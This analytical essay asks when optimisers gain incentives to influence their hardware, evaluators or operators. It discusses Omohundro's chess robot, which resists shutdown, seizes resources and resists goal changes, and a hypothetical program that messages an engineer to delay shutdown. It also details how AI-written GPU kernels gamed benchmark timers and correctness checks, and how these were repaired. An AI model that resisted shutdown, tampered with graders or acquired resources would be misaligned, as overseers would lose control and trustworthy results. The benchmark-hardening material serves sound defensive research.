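# When an optimiser scored on a formal criterion acquires incentives to influence its physical environment

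## What does it mean for an optimiser to have a stake in its surroundings?

An optimiser is a process that finds outputs or actions that score high on some criterion. A route planner, for example, finds the quickest way to drive between two towns. A formal criterion is a rule that assigns every output a score and is stated exactly enough for a machine to apply, such as "score 1 for a valid proof of this theorem and 0 for anything else". This rule doesn't refer to the computer running the search, the electricity that powers it or the people in the building. But AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause harm, have argued since at least 2008 over whether a machine with such a criterion could acquire a reason to interfere with all of these.

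The evaluator is the physical device, program or person that produces the score, such as a proof checker installed on a university server. Physical events can alter the evaluator but not the criterion. For example, anyone with the right password can edit the checker's file, but no edit changes whether a proof is mathematically valid. An operator is a person who runs the system and can stop it, change it or act on its output, such as an engineer who reads the overnight results and decides whether to let the program continue.

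A world model is an internal representation that a system uses to predict the results of its actions. A warehouse robot has one if it works out, before moving, that a certain turn will knock over a shelf. Reinforcement learning is training that makes behaviour more likely when a high score, called reward, follows it. For example, a program might learn a video game by repeating the actions that tended to come before it scored points.

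An optimiser has an incentive to influence part of its surroundings if doing so would raise its score. It could gain by influencing its hardware, since more processors let it examine more candidates; its evaluator, since a broken checker may pass a bad proof; or its operators, since an engineer who delays the shutdown gives the search more time.

This use of the word comes from causal research on AI. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends posts to a user and is scored by clicks. Its designers want it to match posts to the user's existing interests. But if polarising posts would make the user click more predictably, changing the user's opinions raises the score, so the system has an incentive to change them. The incentive depends on where the clicks come from, not on whether the recommender has feelings or knows what an opinion is. It also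 doesn't guarantee any behaviour, because a recommender too crude to find the polarising posts has the same incentive but never acts on it.

### Side effects, selected effects and planned effects

Suppose a company uses a program to design chips. The program proposes layouts of components and wiring, and a simulator estimates how fast each would run. The company manufactures the layout with the highest estimated speed. This layout happens to run hot in one corner, and the chip ends up in a hearing aid that burns someone's ear.

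The burn is a side effect, an effect that has no influence on the score and so none on the choice of output. The program would have picked the same layout if the company had put the chip in a desktop computer, where the heat would have hurt nobody. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the general principle that an agent can never gain utility (the quantity it maximises) by intervening on a variable with no causal path to that utility. Although the layout causally affects the burn, the burn has no causal path to the simulator's estimate.

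Now suppose the company replaces the simulator with a test bench, where engineers build each candidate chip and time it. Some layouts emit radio noise that slows the bench's clock, so these chips appear to finish their work sooner than they do. The program keeps these layouts, varies them and keeps the noisiest variants, until its chips score well mainly because they slow the clock. Slowing the clock is a selected effect, because it raises the score and so layouts that produce it survive, even though nothing in the program represents a clock or a radio wave.

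A toy described by the philosopher Sober helps to separate the two cases. A filter with round holes sorts a batch of marbles in which all the round ones happen to be red and the square ones some other colour. Only red marbles come through, but the filter sorts for shape, because a round green marble would also have come through. Redness corresponds to the burn and roundness to the jamming. To tell which property the filter sorts for, one has to ask what would have happened with different marbles, since those in the tray are all both red and round.

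A planned effect needs more machinery. Suppose the chip program has a world model and an email account for ordering parts and reporting progress. It predicts that the engineer will end the run at six o'clock, that a longer run would find a faster layout, and that a message announcing an imminent breakthrough would persuade the engineer to wait, so it sends the message. The engineer's delay is a planned effect, meaning one that the system predicts and acts to bring about. The program could also use the account to order extra processors, which is influence over hardware, or to ask a technician to recalibrate the clock in its favour.

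An optimiser can predict an effect without planning it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for intention: an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were getting the money anyway, so he intends to collect it. The car's destruction is a side effect, because guaranteeing it would give him no reason to leave the garage alone. By the same test, the chip program plans the engineer's delay, because its message would be pointless if the engineer were certain to stay late. A program that predicted the burnt ear and went ahead regardless would not have planned the burn.

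The test also depends on the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example in which Louis, driving nervously to his uncle's house to kill him, runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted that death and caused it, but he did not intend it, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle. Similarly, the radio noise would count as planned only if the program's model linked it to the clock.

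Side effects can be as harmful as effects the optimiser has an incentive to produce. The side effect is what matters to the person with the burnt ear, and side effects can also grow with optimisation if fast layouts tend to be hot. The two kinds of effect respond differently to repair. Once engineers find a way to cool the corner without losing speed, heating it again would not improve the program's score. But if they shield the clock against radio noise, the search still favours any other way of distorting the clock's reading that it can reach.

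### Omohundro's chess robot

The worry predates this vocabulary. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares recount in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). The best-known argument for taking such stories seriously is in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. According to the paper, without special precautions even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

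In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk on the paper, Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. This definition applies whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains the steps in more detail. The robot has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and this one rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot takes whichever action it expects to yield the most utility. If somebody unplugs it, it wins no more games, so that future has very low utility and actions that prevent it have higher expected utility. Preventing the unplugging becomes an instrumental subgoal, something the robot pursues only as a means.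 If the robot also expects the roboticist to keep trying, then permanently stopping the roboticist has higher expected utility too, since a utility function about chess includes no penalty for murder.

Much the same argument applies to computing power and money. More computing power would improve the robot's chess, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so Omohundro describes the robot breaking into computers and robbing banks. The argument also applies to changes of goal. If someone reprogrammed the robot to play checkers as well, it would play less chess. That outcome scores lower on its present utility function, so the robot has an incentive to prevent the change.

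In Omohundro's talk, the evaluator is a register inside a chess robot that records how many games it has won. If the designers define utility as the number in that register, a small subprogram that keeps adding one to it earns more utility than any amount of chess. Omohundro's remedy is to define utility by what the designers want to happen in the world. This seems to remove the robot's reason to tamper with the register, but the robot still has a reason to guard its plug, because a power cut would stop it from winning real games over the coming years.

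Omohundro (2016) recalls in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that audiences objected to the argument, saying that it anthropomorphises machines or holds only for systems that evolved or have emotions. He maintains that the drives apply to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria. This answers the objection about emotions, and no step in the argument depends on a fear of death. But bacteria are a weak example because their self-protection has a different origin from the robot's. A bacterium swims away from poison because its ancestors left more descendants when they did so, which makes its self-protection a selected effect. The robot's self-protection is a planned effect, which requires an ability to plan that a bacterium doesn't need.

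### What the argument assumes

The robot must reason about its own future in the world. Omohundro mentions this in passing, when he makes part of his case depend on the system's having "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". Benson-Tilsen and Soares state the condition explicitly. Their paperclip-making machine has a strong incentive to preserve itself, provided it predicts that its own destruction would leave the universe with fewer paperclips. For the chess robot, this means that its world model must include the robot, the plug and the person reaching for it; its utility must count games it has not yet begun; and at least one of its available actions must affect the plug.

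Omohundro draws on economics to explain why he expects powerful systems to meet such requirements. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using time and energy without improving its position. Agents with inconsistent preferences waste resources or lose them to competitors, so a system able to improve itself will remove the inconsistencies and end up behaving as if it maximised expected utility. Even if this argument is right, it shows only that the system will be consistent about the outcomes it compares. For example, a program can rank chess positions with perfect consistency without ever comparing two states of a power cable.

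The mathematical version does not fill the gap, and is not really meant to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions, with an agent that picks the best feasible plan for all of them together. Resources can only widen its choice of plans, so it generally takes them wherever they require little to acquire, even from regions whose condition does not affect its utility, unless the utility function gives it a specific reason to abstain. The result is relevant to critics who accept that the machine would plan across the whole world but expect it to behave well, for example because cooperation benefits it, but it does not apply to a machine whose plans are confined to the chessboard, because the model begins with an agent that can act in every region.

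The common reply to Omohundro concerns that same chess machine. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that people define the space a chess program searches and that the program's goal has meaning only relative to that space, so stepping outside it to seize computing power would be "impossible by definition". *Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post, makes the point from behaviour, noting that a chess program does not seek out extra games, try to frustrate a human opponent or protest when the opponent makes an illegal move.

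The reply works for chess programs as people actually build them. Such a program may look twenty moves ahead, but it considers only moves on a board, not the engineers around it. "By definition" is still too strong. People also defined the space of chip layouts, and it contains only layouts, yet some of those layouts jammed a clock. A closed list of outputs rules out planning about the world, but the outputs can still have physical effects, and those effects can still affect the score.

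Responsible Intelligent Systems also concedes that a chess algorithm whose available tactics extended beyond the game could be expected to find the ones Omohundro describes. The post treats this as begging the question, since nobody would be surprised if a military drone that had learned chess killed its opponent. That is reasonable for chess, but people now build many systems that can act outside their task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems, seemingly to learn how the test was scored.

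People who agree that chess programs are harmless still disagree about why. In the discussion under *Chess bots do not have goals*, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, attributes their harmlessness to the small number of possible outputs, few enough to list and check in advance, and denies that the absence of a goal has anything to do with it. The post itself attributes it to the narrowness of the training. The two explanations lead to different conclusions about a system with a narrow task and a vast range of outputs, such as a theorem prover. They also bear on machines that do original science, which, according to the 2024 report *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, would have to act for the sake of outcomes. All of these systems are optimisers, but whether one has a stake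 in its surroundings depends on how people build, score and train it.

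## Why can a search over outputs ignore the machine it runs on?

A pure search is the simplest kind of optimiser to analyse. It generates candidate outputs, scores each with a fixed function and returns the best, without predicting how an output will affect the world.

Google Maps is a familiar example. It considers many routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used it in 2012 to argue that researchers worried about AI were neglecting software of this type. *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a post for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes his argument. Karnofsky concludes that the program has no reason to trick the driver. A better explanation for this than the one he gives is that the program maximises over routes, and deceiving the driver would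 not improve any route's score. He says it isn't trying to maximise anything, but picking the best-scoring route is maximising.

Suppose a search returns the candidate x with the highest score f(x), and f is a mathematical function of x alone, so the same x gets the same score on any computer at any time. Running x may also change the world, for example by warming a processor, but f does not depend on that warmth. The warmth therefore cannot change how the candidates rank or which one wins.

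More computing power would still help, because a search that examines n candidates returns the best of them, and the best score never falls as n grows. This gives the engineers a reason to buy more processors. But the search scores only candidates, and no candidate scores higher for obtaining a processor. If a candidate somehow did obtain one, the search might then find a better output, but the higher score would go to that output and not to the candidate that obtained the processor. For Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, an action that obtains computing power gets credit for the wins that follow.

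### A search for a sorting procedure

Suppose a program searches for a procedure that sorts any five numbers. Each step compares two of the numbers. The program rejects any procedure that fails on any of the 120 possible starting orders. It scores the rest by how many comparisons they need for the worst starting order, and the lowest count wins. The four procedures below are standard ones, but their physical effects are invented.

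| Procedure | Comparisons needed | Invented physical effect of running it |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 10 | Frees memory, so the search can test more candidates |
| Nine-step sorting network | 9 | Makes the computer's clock run slow |
| Binary insertion | 8 | None |
| Merge insertion | 7 | Overheats the processor and shortens its life |

Merge insertion sorts five numbers in at most seven comparisons. It sorts two pairs and compares their larger members, which takes three comparisons and leaves three of the numbers in a known order. It then inserts the remaining two numbers using two comparisons each. No procedure can guarantee fewer than seven, because six comparisons with two possible results each can distinguish at most 64 of the 120 possible orders, and interfering with the computer can't change that limit.

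The winner, merge insertion, is also the only candidate that damages the machine running the search. If we swap the effects, so that merge insertion frees memory and bubble sort overheats the processor, merge insertion still wins. Everything in the last column is therefore a side effect. Neither harmful nor beneficial effects influence which candidate wins, so the search has no tendency to seize memory or to spare the processor.

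This assumes that the evaluator finishes and returns the true count. If a procedure crashed the computer during its test, the search would never output that procedure, whatever its count, because the machine would no longer be computing f.

### What a search carries from one candidate to the next

Whether a long search could favour physical effects that build up, with each candidate making later effects possible, depends on what information the search retains.

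An exhaustive search tries every candidate its designers include and remembers only the best so far and its score. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, applied this method to programs that sort three numbers, counting processor instructions instead of comparisons. Covering roughly 10^32 programs took more than three days, even with rules for skipping many of them, and they concluded that no program shorter than 17 instructions exists. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, then published one with 14. The original search probably missed it because Neri's program jumps between parts of its code, and that search included only programs that don't.

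Gradient descent adjusts a set of numbers in small steps, each in the direction that improves the score fastest. Suppose the score is −(x − 3)², which is highest when x is 3. At x = 0 the slope is 6, and a step of one tenth of the slope moves x to 0.6. The slope there is 4.8, so the next step moves x to 1.08. The method stores the current numbers and, in some versions, an average of recent slopes. If raising x also warmed the room, the slopes would stay the same, because temperature is not in the formula. A count of comparisons has no slope because it changes in whole numbers. Engineers therefore use gradient descent for smoother criteria, such as a neural network's error on a set of examples. Gradient descent does not plan, though the network it produces may be able to.

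Tree search builds a candidate piece by piece, recording how often it has explored each beginning and how good the results look. For a sorting procedure, one beginning is to compare the first two numbers and then the next two. AlphaDev, the main system that Mankowitz and colleagues built, works this way. It adds one instruction at a time, looks ahead through possible continuations, and favours the instruction that the look-ahead visited most often. A neural network guides the look-ahead and learns from each finished attempt. AlphaDev's shortest program for sorting five numbers had 42 instructions, against 46 for the human benchmark.

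AlphaDev, which Mankowitz and colleagues call an agent, predicts some consequences of its actions. Part of its network represents how a program changes the values in memory and in the processor's registers (small storage slots), but it represents nothing else about the computer. As long as the score is a count of instructions, overheating the processor doesn't change a program's score.

The team also tried a simpler version that stores a single program, changes it at random and usually keeps a change that improves the score. In the worst case this version explored 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev explored at most 12 million. AlphaDev's richer memory made the search far more efficient without giving it an incentive to influence the hardware. This is some evidence against treating the power of a search as a measure of its danger.

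### Selection and control

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski draws a broader distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). Selection tries many candidates and returns one. Demski's example is simulated annealing, which repeatedly constructs a candidate and evaluates it. Such a process can test anything in its search space, an early choice does not change how good a later one is, and only the final output matters. Control takes a single course of action in the world. A heat-seeking missile steers using its sensors. It cannot go back to try another path, and each turn affects which turns are possible later.

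This helps explain why controllers are more likely than searches to benefit from influencing their surroundings. If something damages a missile's steering now, the missile will miss its target later. By contrast, merge insertion needs seven comparisons whichever candidate the search tested before it, so the search gains nothing by arranging its earlier tests. Still, a controller need not plan. A thermostat only switches the heating on when the room is cold. Demski suggests that a guided missile may use a simple world model but steer by an explicit formula. If so, it never compares alternative futures and therefore cannot plan to protect itself.

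Several of Demski's own examples don't fit neatly into the distinction between selection and control. A chess program is a controller during a real game, because every move counts. But to choose a move, it runs a selection process over many possible moves and discards nearly all of them. According to Demski, putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a powerful controller. Doing so also removes the protection that the sorting search had. If the positions in the search describe engineers and power cables instead of a chessboard, the search will rank plans for dealing with them.

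Another awkward case is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. As in selection, the machines stay the same and the gambler can return to any of them. Demski nevertheless counts the problem as control, because the gambler wins or loses real money on every pull, whereas testing a bad candidate in the sorting search only takes time. Demski regards evolution as obviously selection, yet it resembles control in having no final output for which the earlier organisms were only trials.

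How a program searches also depends on how much computation each test takes. If tests took none, it could test every candidate and return the best. The more computation each test takes, the more carefully the program has to choose what to test, and if it can't run any tests, it has to output one guess, which Demski counts as pure control. Between these extremes, some searches build a model of where good candidates lie and use it to plan their next tests.

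A search that manages computing time as a scarce resource comes closer to having an incentive to influence its hardware. If it could order another processor, its planning could favour doing so. But when it can only choose which sorting procedure to test next, better planning helps it find merge insertion sooner without changing the hardware.

Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system, and admits to being "still somewhat confused" about this. The argument about sorting depends on what determines the score and which options the system compares, and one can check both without deciding whether a chess program is a selector or a controller.

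### Searching in a model and searching in the world

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, thinks it is more useful to ask where the candidates are. His 2021 post *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* gives the example of someone looking through a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. They can put the rocks on a balance one at a time, discarding any that are too heavy and keeping the best so far. Or they can weigh every rock first, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and run the same comparisons on the numbers. The steps are identical, but the first method is a search in the world and the second is a search in a model of it. The spreadsheet adds sources of error, such as a badly calibrated scale, but people can reuse it for other tasks, such as finding the lightest rock.

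A search in a model cannot favour a property that the model leaves out. One commenter on the post points out that a list of masses cannot help find the most beautiful rock. The same limitation makes a route planner harmless, since a map of roads and traffic contains no information about how to deceive a driver.

The sorting search can count comparisons by analysing each procedure's code or by running the procedure on a processor. Both methods should give merge insertion a score of seven. But running the procedures lets them affect the computer during the search, and a bad enough effect could interfere with the counter.

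Searching in a model is no guarantee of indifference, because everything depends on what the model contains. The chess robot's model includes its plug.

Other commenters doubt that the line between the two forms of search is sharp. One imagines a missile that flies to its target's rough location by GPS and then homes in with sensors, and compares it to a person who looks back and forth between a phone map and the street. Someone replies that all of the person's searching happens in a model, because their brain combines the phone and the street into one prediction of where to walk. Another commenter thinks the two forms of search differ only in degree.

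The most damaging objection is that a model is physical too, so the two searches differ only in where they store their information. Models on every computer are indeed physical. The spreadsheet, for example, is a pattern of charges in a chip, and a strong enough jolt would change it. That doesn't mean a search will favour rocks that jolt the chip. But the assumption that the score depends on x alone, which is exact in mathematics, holds only approximately for any actual machine.

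### When someone uses the output

The output of a pure search can have large effects after the search has ended, but this doesn't show that the search prefers any of them. Mankowitz and colleagues report that their programs for sorting three, four and five numbers are now part of a standard C++ library. They estimate that computers run these routines trillions of times a day, which must have some effect on global electricity use. The search that found the programs counted instructions, so this effect played no part in the ranking. The engineers did consider what would happen in use. For five numbers, they chose a 43-instruction program over the 42-instruction one because it led to a more efficient version in C++.

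The objection is stronger if the score refers to consequences. A program might score plans by how many paperclips each would produce if somebody carried it out. *Tools want to become agents* argues that for almost any goal the best plan would be to turn the program into an agent with that goal, since a capable AI is an unusually effective resource for whoever controls it. This plan could score highest even though the program gains nothing by becoming an agent. But such a program has to predict what its outputs will do in the world, so it is no longer a pure search, and its best-scoring plan may be dangerous to follow.

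Even then, the result depends on what the program scores. *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* contrasts a search for a plan with a search for a message. If the program scores each plan by what would happen if a person followed it, an effective plan that sounds appalling still scores higher than a weaker one that sounds attractive, so disguising a plan doesn't raise its score. If the program scores each message by what will happen once a person has read it, the search favours persuasive messages.

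The same can happen with a route planner. One commenter on that post imagines a version of Google Maps that learns from the journeys people make. A route's score would then depend on what drivers do, so the route could rank higher because of its effect on them. The planner might learn to send drivers past places where they like to stop, or along roads with more accidents if failing to arrive doesn't count against a route.

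Another objection is that a search that can rewrite its own procedure has a wider range of outputs than its task suggests. Suppose the program that searches for sorting procedures can also propose changes to its own code, and keeps those that lead it to better procedures later. A change that claims more memory would then get credit for whatever the enlarged search finds, whereas bubble sort never got credit for freeing memory. Some of the outputs are now instructions to the computer running the search, even if the engineers still think of them all as sorting procedures.

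## What changes when the score is a physical measurement?

The sorting search gave each candidate x a score f(x) that did not depend on the state of the computer. Often, though, nobody can write the desired property as a function of the candidate alone. For instance, no exact formula gives the running time of a program on a modern processor, so engineers run the program and time it. The score is then a measurement, F(x, s), where s is the state of the machine and the measuring device during the test, including the processor's temperature, the contents of memory, the accuracy of the clock and the code that reports the result.

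Running x can change s. A candidate can therefore get a better reading either by having more of the property that the engineers want or by putting the machine into a state that improves the reading regardless of that property. The search selects only on the reading, so if two programs are equally fast and one of them slows the clock, the search keeps that one. Slowing the clock is then a selected effect, as it was for the noisy chip layouts.

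Part of s also varies by chance. A program may get a good reading because a background task finished just before its test. A search that keeps the best reading will keep some lucky candidates too. Their advantage tends to disappear when engineers repeat the test, but a program that slows the clock will slow it again.

### Timing the sorting procedures

Suppose the engineers score the four sorting procedures by time instead of by number of comparisons. For simplicity, let each comparison take 10 nanoseconds on a cool processor and everything else take no time. The sorting network makes the clock run at 70% of its proper speed. Merge insertion heats the processor, so each comparison takes 12 nanoseconds. These physical effects are still invented.

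| Procedure | Comparisons | Actual time | Time on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 10 | 100 ns | 100 ns |
| Nine-step sorting network | 9 | 90 ns | 63 ns |
| Binary insertion | 8 | 80 ns | 80 ns |
| Merge insertion | 7 | 84 ns | 84 ns |

The sorting network wins, although two of the other procedures are faster. With a clock that the network can't disturb, binary insertion would win.

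Merge insertion won when the engineers counted comparisons, but it now loses with either clock because the heat it generates slows it down. The search now tends to avoid overheating the processor, but only when the heat slows a procedure during its own test, so this tendency doesn't protect the hardware in general. If the heat shortened the processor's life without slowing it, merge insertion would take 70 nanoseconds and win on an accurate clock. Bubble sort still gains nothing by freeing memory.

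### Circuits evolved on real hardware

Researchers saw this kind of selection in electronic circuits in the 1990s. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first evolutionary search to configure a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells that software can rewire. The search used a 100-cell corner of the chip, and a string of 1,800 bits specified how the cells connected and what each one did.

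The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or a capacitor to time the input. Thompson's circuit had neither, and its cells respond in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times shorter than the periods of the tones.

The search began with 50 random strings. It loaded each onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining and mutating parents, favouring high scorers. The best of the random circuits held its output at 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output.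 By about generation 4,100, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing cells at constant values and leaving each one fixed if the circuit still worked as well. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, and fixing one of them severely degraded it. Thompson suggests these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

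The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but made errors when a 60-watt light bulb warmed the chip to 43°C or open laboratory windows cooled it to 23.5°C. Its score fell by about 7% on a different region of the same chip, and another 100 generations of evolution there restored perfect performance.

The score was still correct, since the circuit did distinguish the tones, and selection favoured the stray coupling because it helped. But the device that averaged the output voltage had a flaw that rewarded useless circuits. It responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a circuit that merely connected its input to its output could score above zero, and a search that reached such a circuit got stuck there. Thompson removed this advantage by adjusting the scoring formula by less than 1%.

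*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports a clearer case of a circuit that scored well without doing its task. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. The search could use ten transistors and no capacitors. Early attempts that rewarded only oscillation failed, because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output signal, even noise, and added credit for a steady frequency close to the target.

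Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits that scored highly did not oscillate stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over the two-millisecond sampling period to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. Layzell had given no credit for frequencies of 60 Hz or below, so that circuits could not score by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, but this rule did not exclude radio signals.

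Other circuits in this research depended on equipment that nobody thought of as part of the experiment. Some worked only with an oscilloscope attached, because it gave them a path to zero volts. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmers would have had to specify in advance every way the surroundings could affect the circuit.

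The radio circuit used its surroundings but did not alter them, since the computers would have emitted the same signals without it. Selection doesn't distinguish between using the surroundings and altering them, so a circuit that disturbed the frequency meter until it showed a steady 25 kHz would also have scored well.

### Generated programs that exploit the timer

Automated searches now write programs, called kernels, for graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI systems. Each kernel performs one calculation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Many researchers test AI-written kernels on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that each include a reference program in PyTorch, a software library. A kernel's speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the kernel's own, and the speedup counts only if the two programs' outputs match within a small tolerance.

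In February 2025 the company Sakana AI released a system that uses language models to write kernels. The system tests the kernels, shows the models earlier correct ones in order of speed and asks for better ones. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speedup of 1.52 on the 186 tasks where the system matched or beat PyTorch, with speedups above 50 for some operations.

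Some of these results were false. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined the kernels found that the system had avoided the correctness check in some cases. Sakana confirmed the problem within four days of the report. The company attributed it to "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", as quoted in the trade article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana apologised and promised a revised paper.

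*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, explains how a kernel can pass while computing nothing, which makes it extremely fast. The reference program leaves the correct answer in the computer's memory. If the evaluation code then reads the kernel's output from the same place, it gets that answer and accepts it.

Other programs have exploited the timer. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with speedup as the reward. A graphics processor can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one. In the team's initial version, 82 of the 250 generated programs created extra streams and moved work onto them. The timer was accurate but stopped before that work finished, so the average reported speedup was 18-fold, although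 the computation itself was no faster.

Community users found a different exploit in the same project. A program returned an object that stored the inputs and did the calculation only after the timer had stopped, when the benchmark compared the object with the reference answer.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, flagged 14.5% of the submissions from the team's own kernel-writing agents for exploiting the evaluation. Some programs stored an answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. Others replaced the function that reports elapsed time, which changes the evaluator itself.

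One of NVIDIA's cases could easily have begun as a programming mistake. The program recorded a set of instructions so that the processor could replay them quickly, but the main calculation ran outside the recording. The first pass gave the right answer, but the benchmark timed the replays, which did almost nothing. A search would keep this program whether or not the model that wrote it had noticed the error, because the false reading improves its score. Language models do know what timers are, though, and some agents tamper with graders deliberately.

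Some false speedups don't depend on the state of the machine. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel passed by returning its input unchanged. It scored a speedup of 374. It would have passed even on a perfectly isolated machine with a perfect clock, because the formal criterion didn't require it to handle negative numbers.

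Researchers also disagree about which speedups are false. One KernelBench task multiplies a grid of numbers by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal. The reference program spends most of its time multiplying by those zeros. Li and colleagues present a program that skips this work as a 64-fold improvement. Sakana's follow-up study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), excludes the task as contaminated because its reference is so inefficient. The program is faster than the reference, but the reference is a poor standard of comparison. When the follow-up study excluded all the tasks it considered contaminated, its average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49. That fall reflects slow reference programs as well as exploits, so it does not measure how often programs cheated.

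### Repairing the benchmarks

Li and colleagues found that changing the model's instructions was not enough to stop the timing exploit, so they changed the timer. Their repairs and NVIDIA's each block a specific way a program can affect the reading.

| Exploit | Why the reading improves | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Move work to another stream | The timer stops before the work does | Wait for every stream, or forbid extra ones |
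| Return an unfinished result | The calculation happens after timing | Accept only fully computed outputs |
| Store an answer for reuse | The timed runs skip the calculation | Vary the inputs and their memory addresses |
| Replace the timing function | The new function reports a false duration | Check that the function's memory address has not changed |

The Stanford lab suggests a check that does not depend on knowing the exploit. No program can finish before the hardware has had time to do the arithmetic and move the data, so its running time must be at least

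T = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second).

Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers takes about 137 billion operations. An NVIDIA H100 processor can perform at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision used here, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data needs at least 0.029 milliseconds. A reading below 0.138 milliseconds therefore suggests that something has gone wrong. But a legitimate program can also fall below the limit if it uses a shortcut that the calculation of the limit leaves out, so NVIDIA's benchmark treats such a reading as a reason to inspect the program. A program that really takes 2 milliseconds but makes the timer show 0.5 would pass this check.

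Li and colleagues catch other false readings by retesting. When a program appears more than three times as fast as the reference, they run it on another processor of the same model and accept the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This can remove a reading that depends on a temporary condition of one processor, much as moving Thompson's circuit showed that it depended on one patch of silicon. Retesting can't catch the stream exploit, which works on every processor.

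The Stanford lab admits that new exploits keep appearing after it patches the known ones, and that they are often harder to detect. Patching, like shielding the chip program's clock against radio noise, blocks only one way of exploiting the score. The lab recommends inspecting high-scoring programs by hand, and NVIDIA requires human review before a program can become one of the benchmark's baselines.

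In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested seven leading models with a repaired version of KernelBench. The average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Exploits account for only part of the fall. On tasks that combine several operations, letting PyTorch use a faster mode of arithmetic lowered the model's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and extra tests for incorrect programs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On tasks with a single operation, where exploits were more common, the extra tests alone lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17.

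In *RealisticTritonBench*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) install each kernel in a complete AI framework and time the whole system rather than the kernel alone. They argue that this makes exploits harder because an improvement corresponds to a real gain in performance. This seems right for the stream exploit, since a system that needs the kernel's result still has to wait for it. The models they tested produced almost no average speedup across the 31 tasks.

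### Searches that improve their own hardware

A search can also influence its own hardware because people set it that task. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the versions that score best on automatic tests. It found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also simplified a circuit for a forthcoming Google AI chip. Another of its programs cut 1% from the training time of Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve uses.

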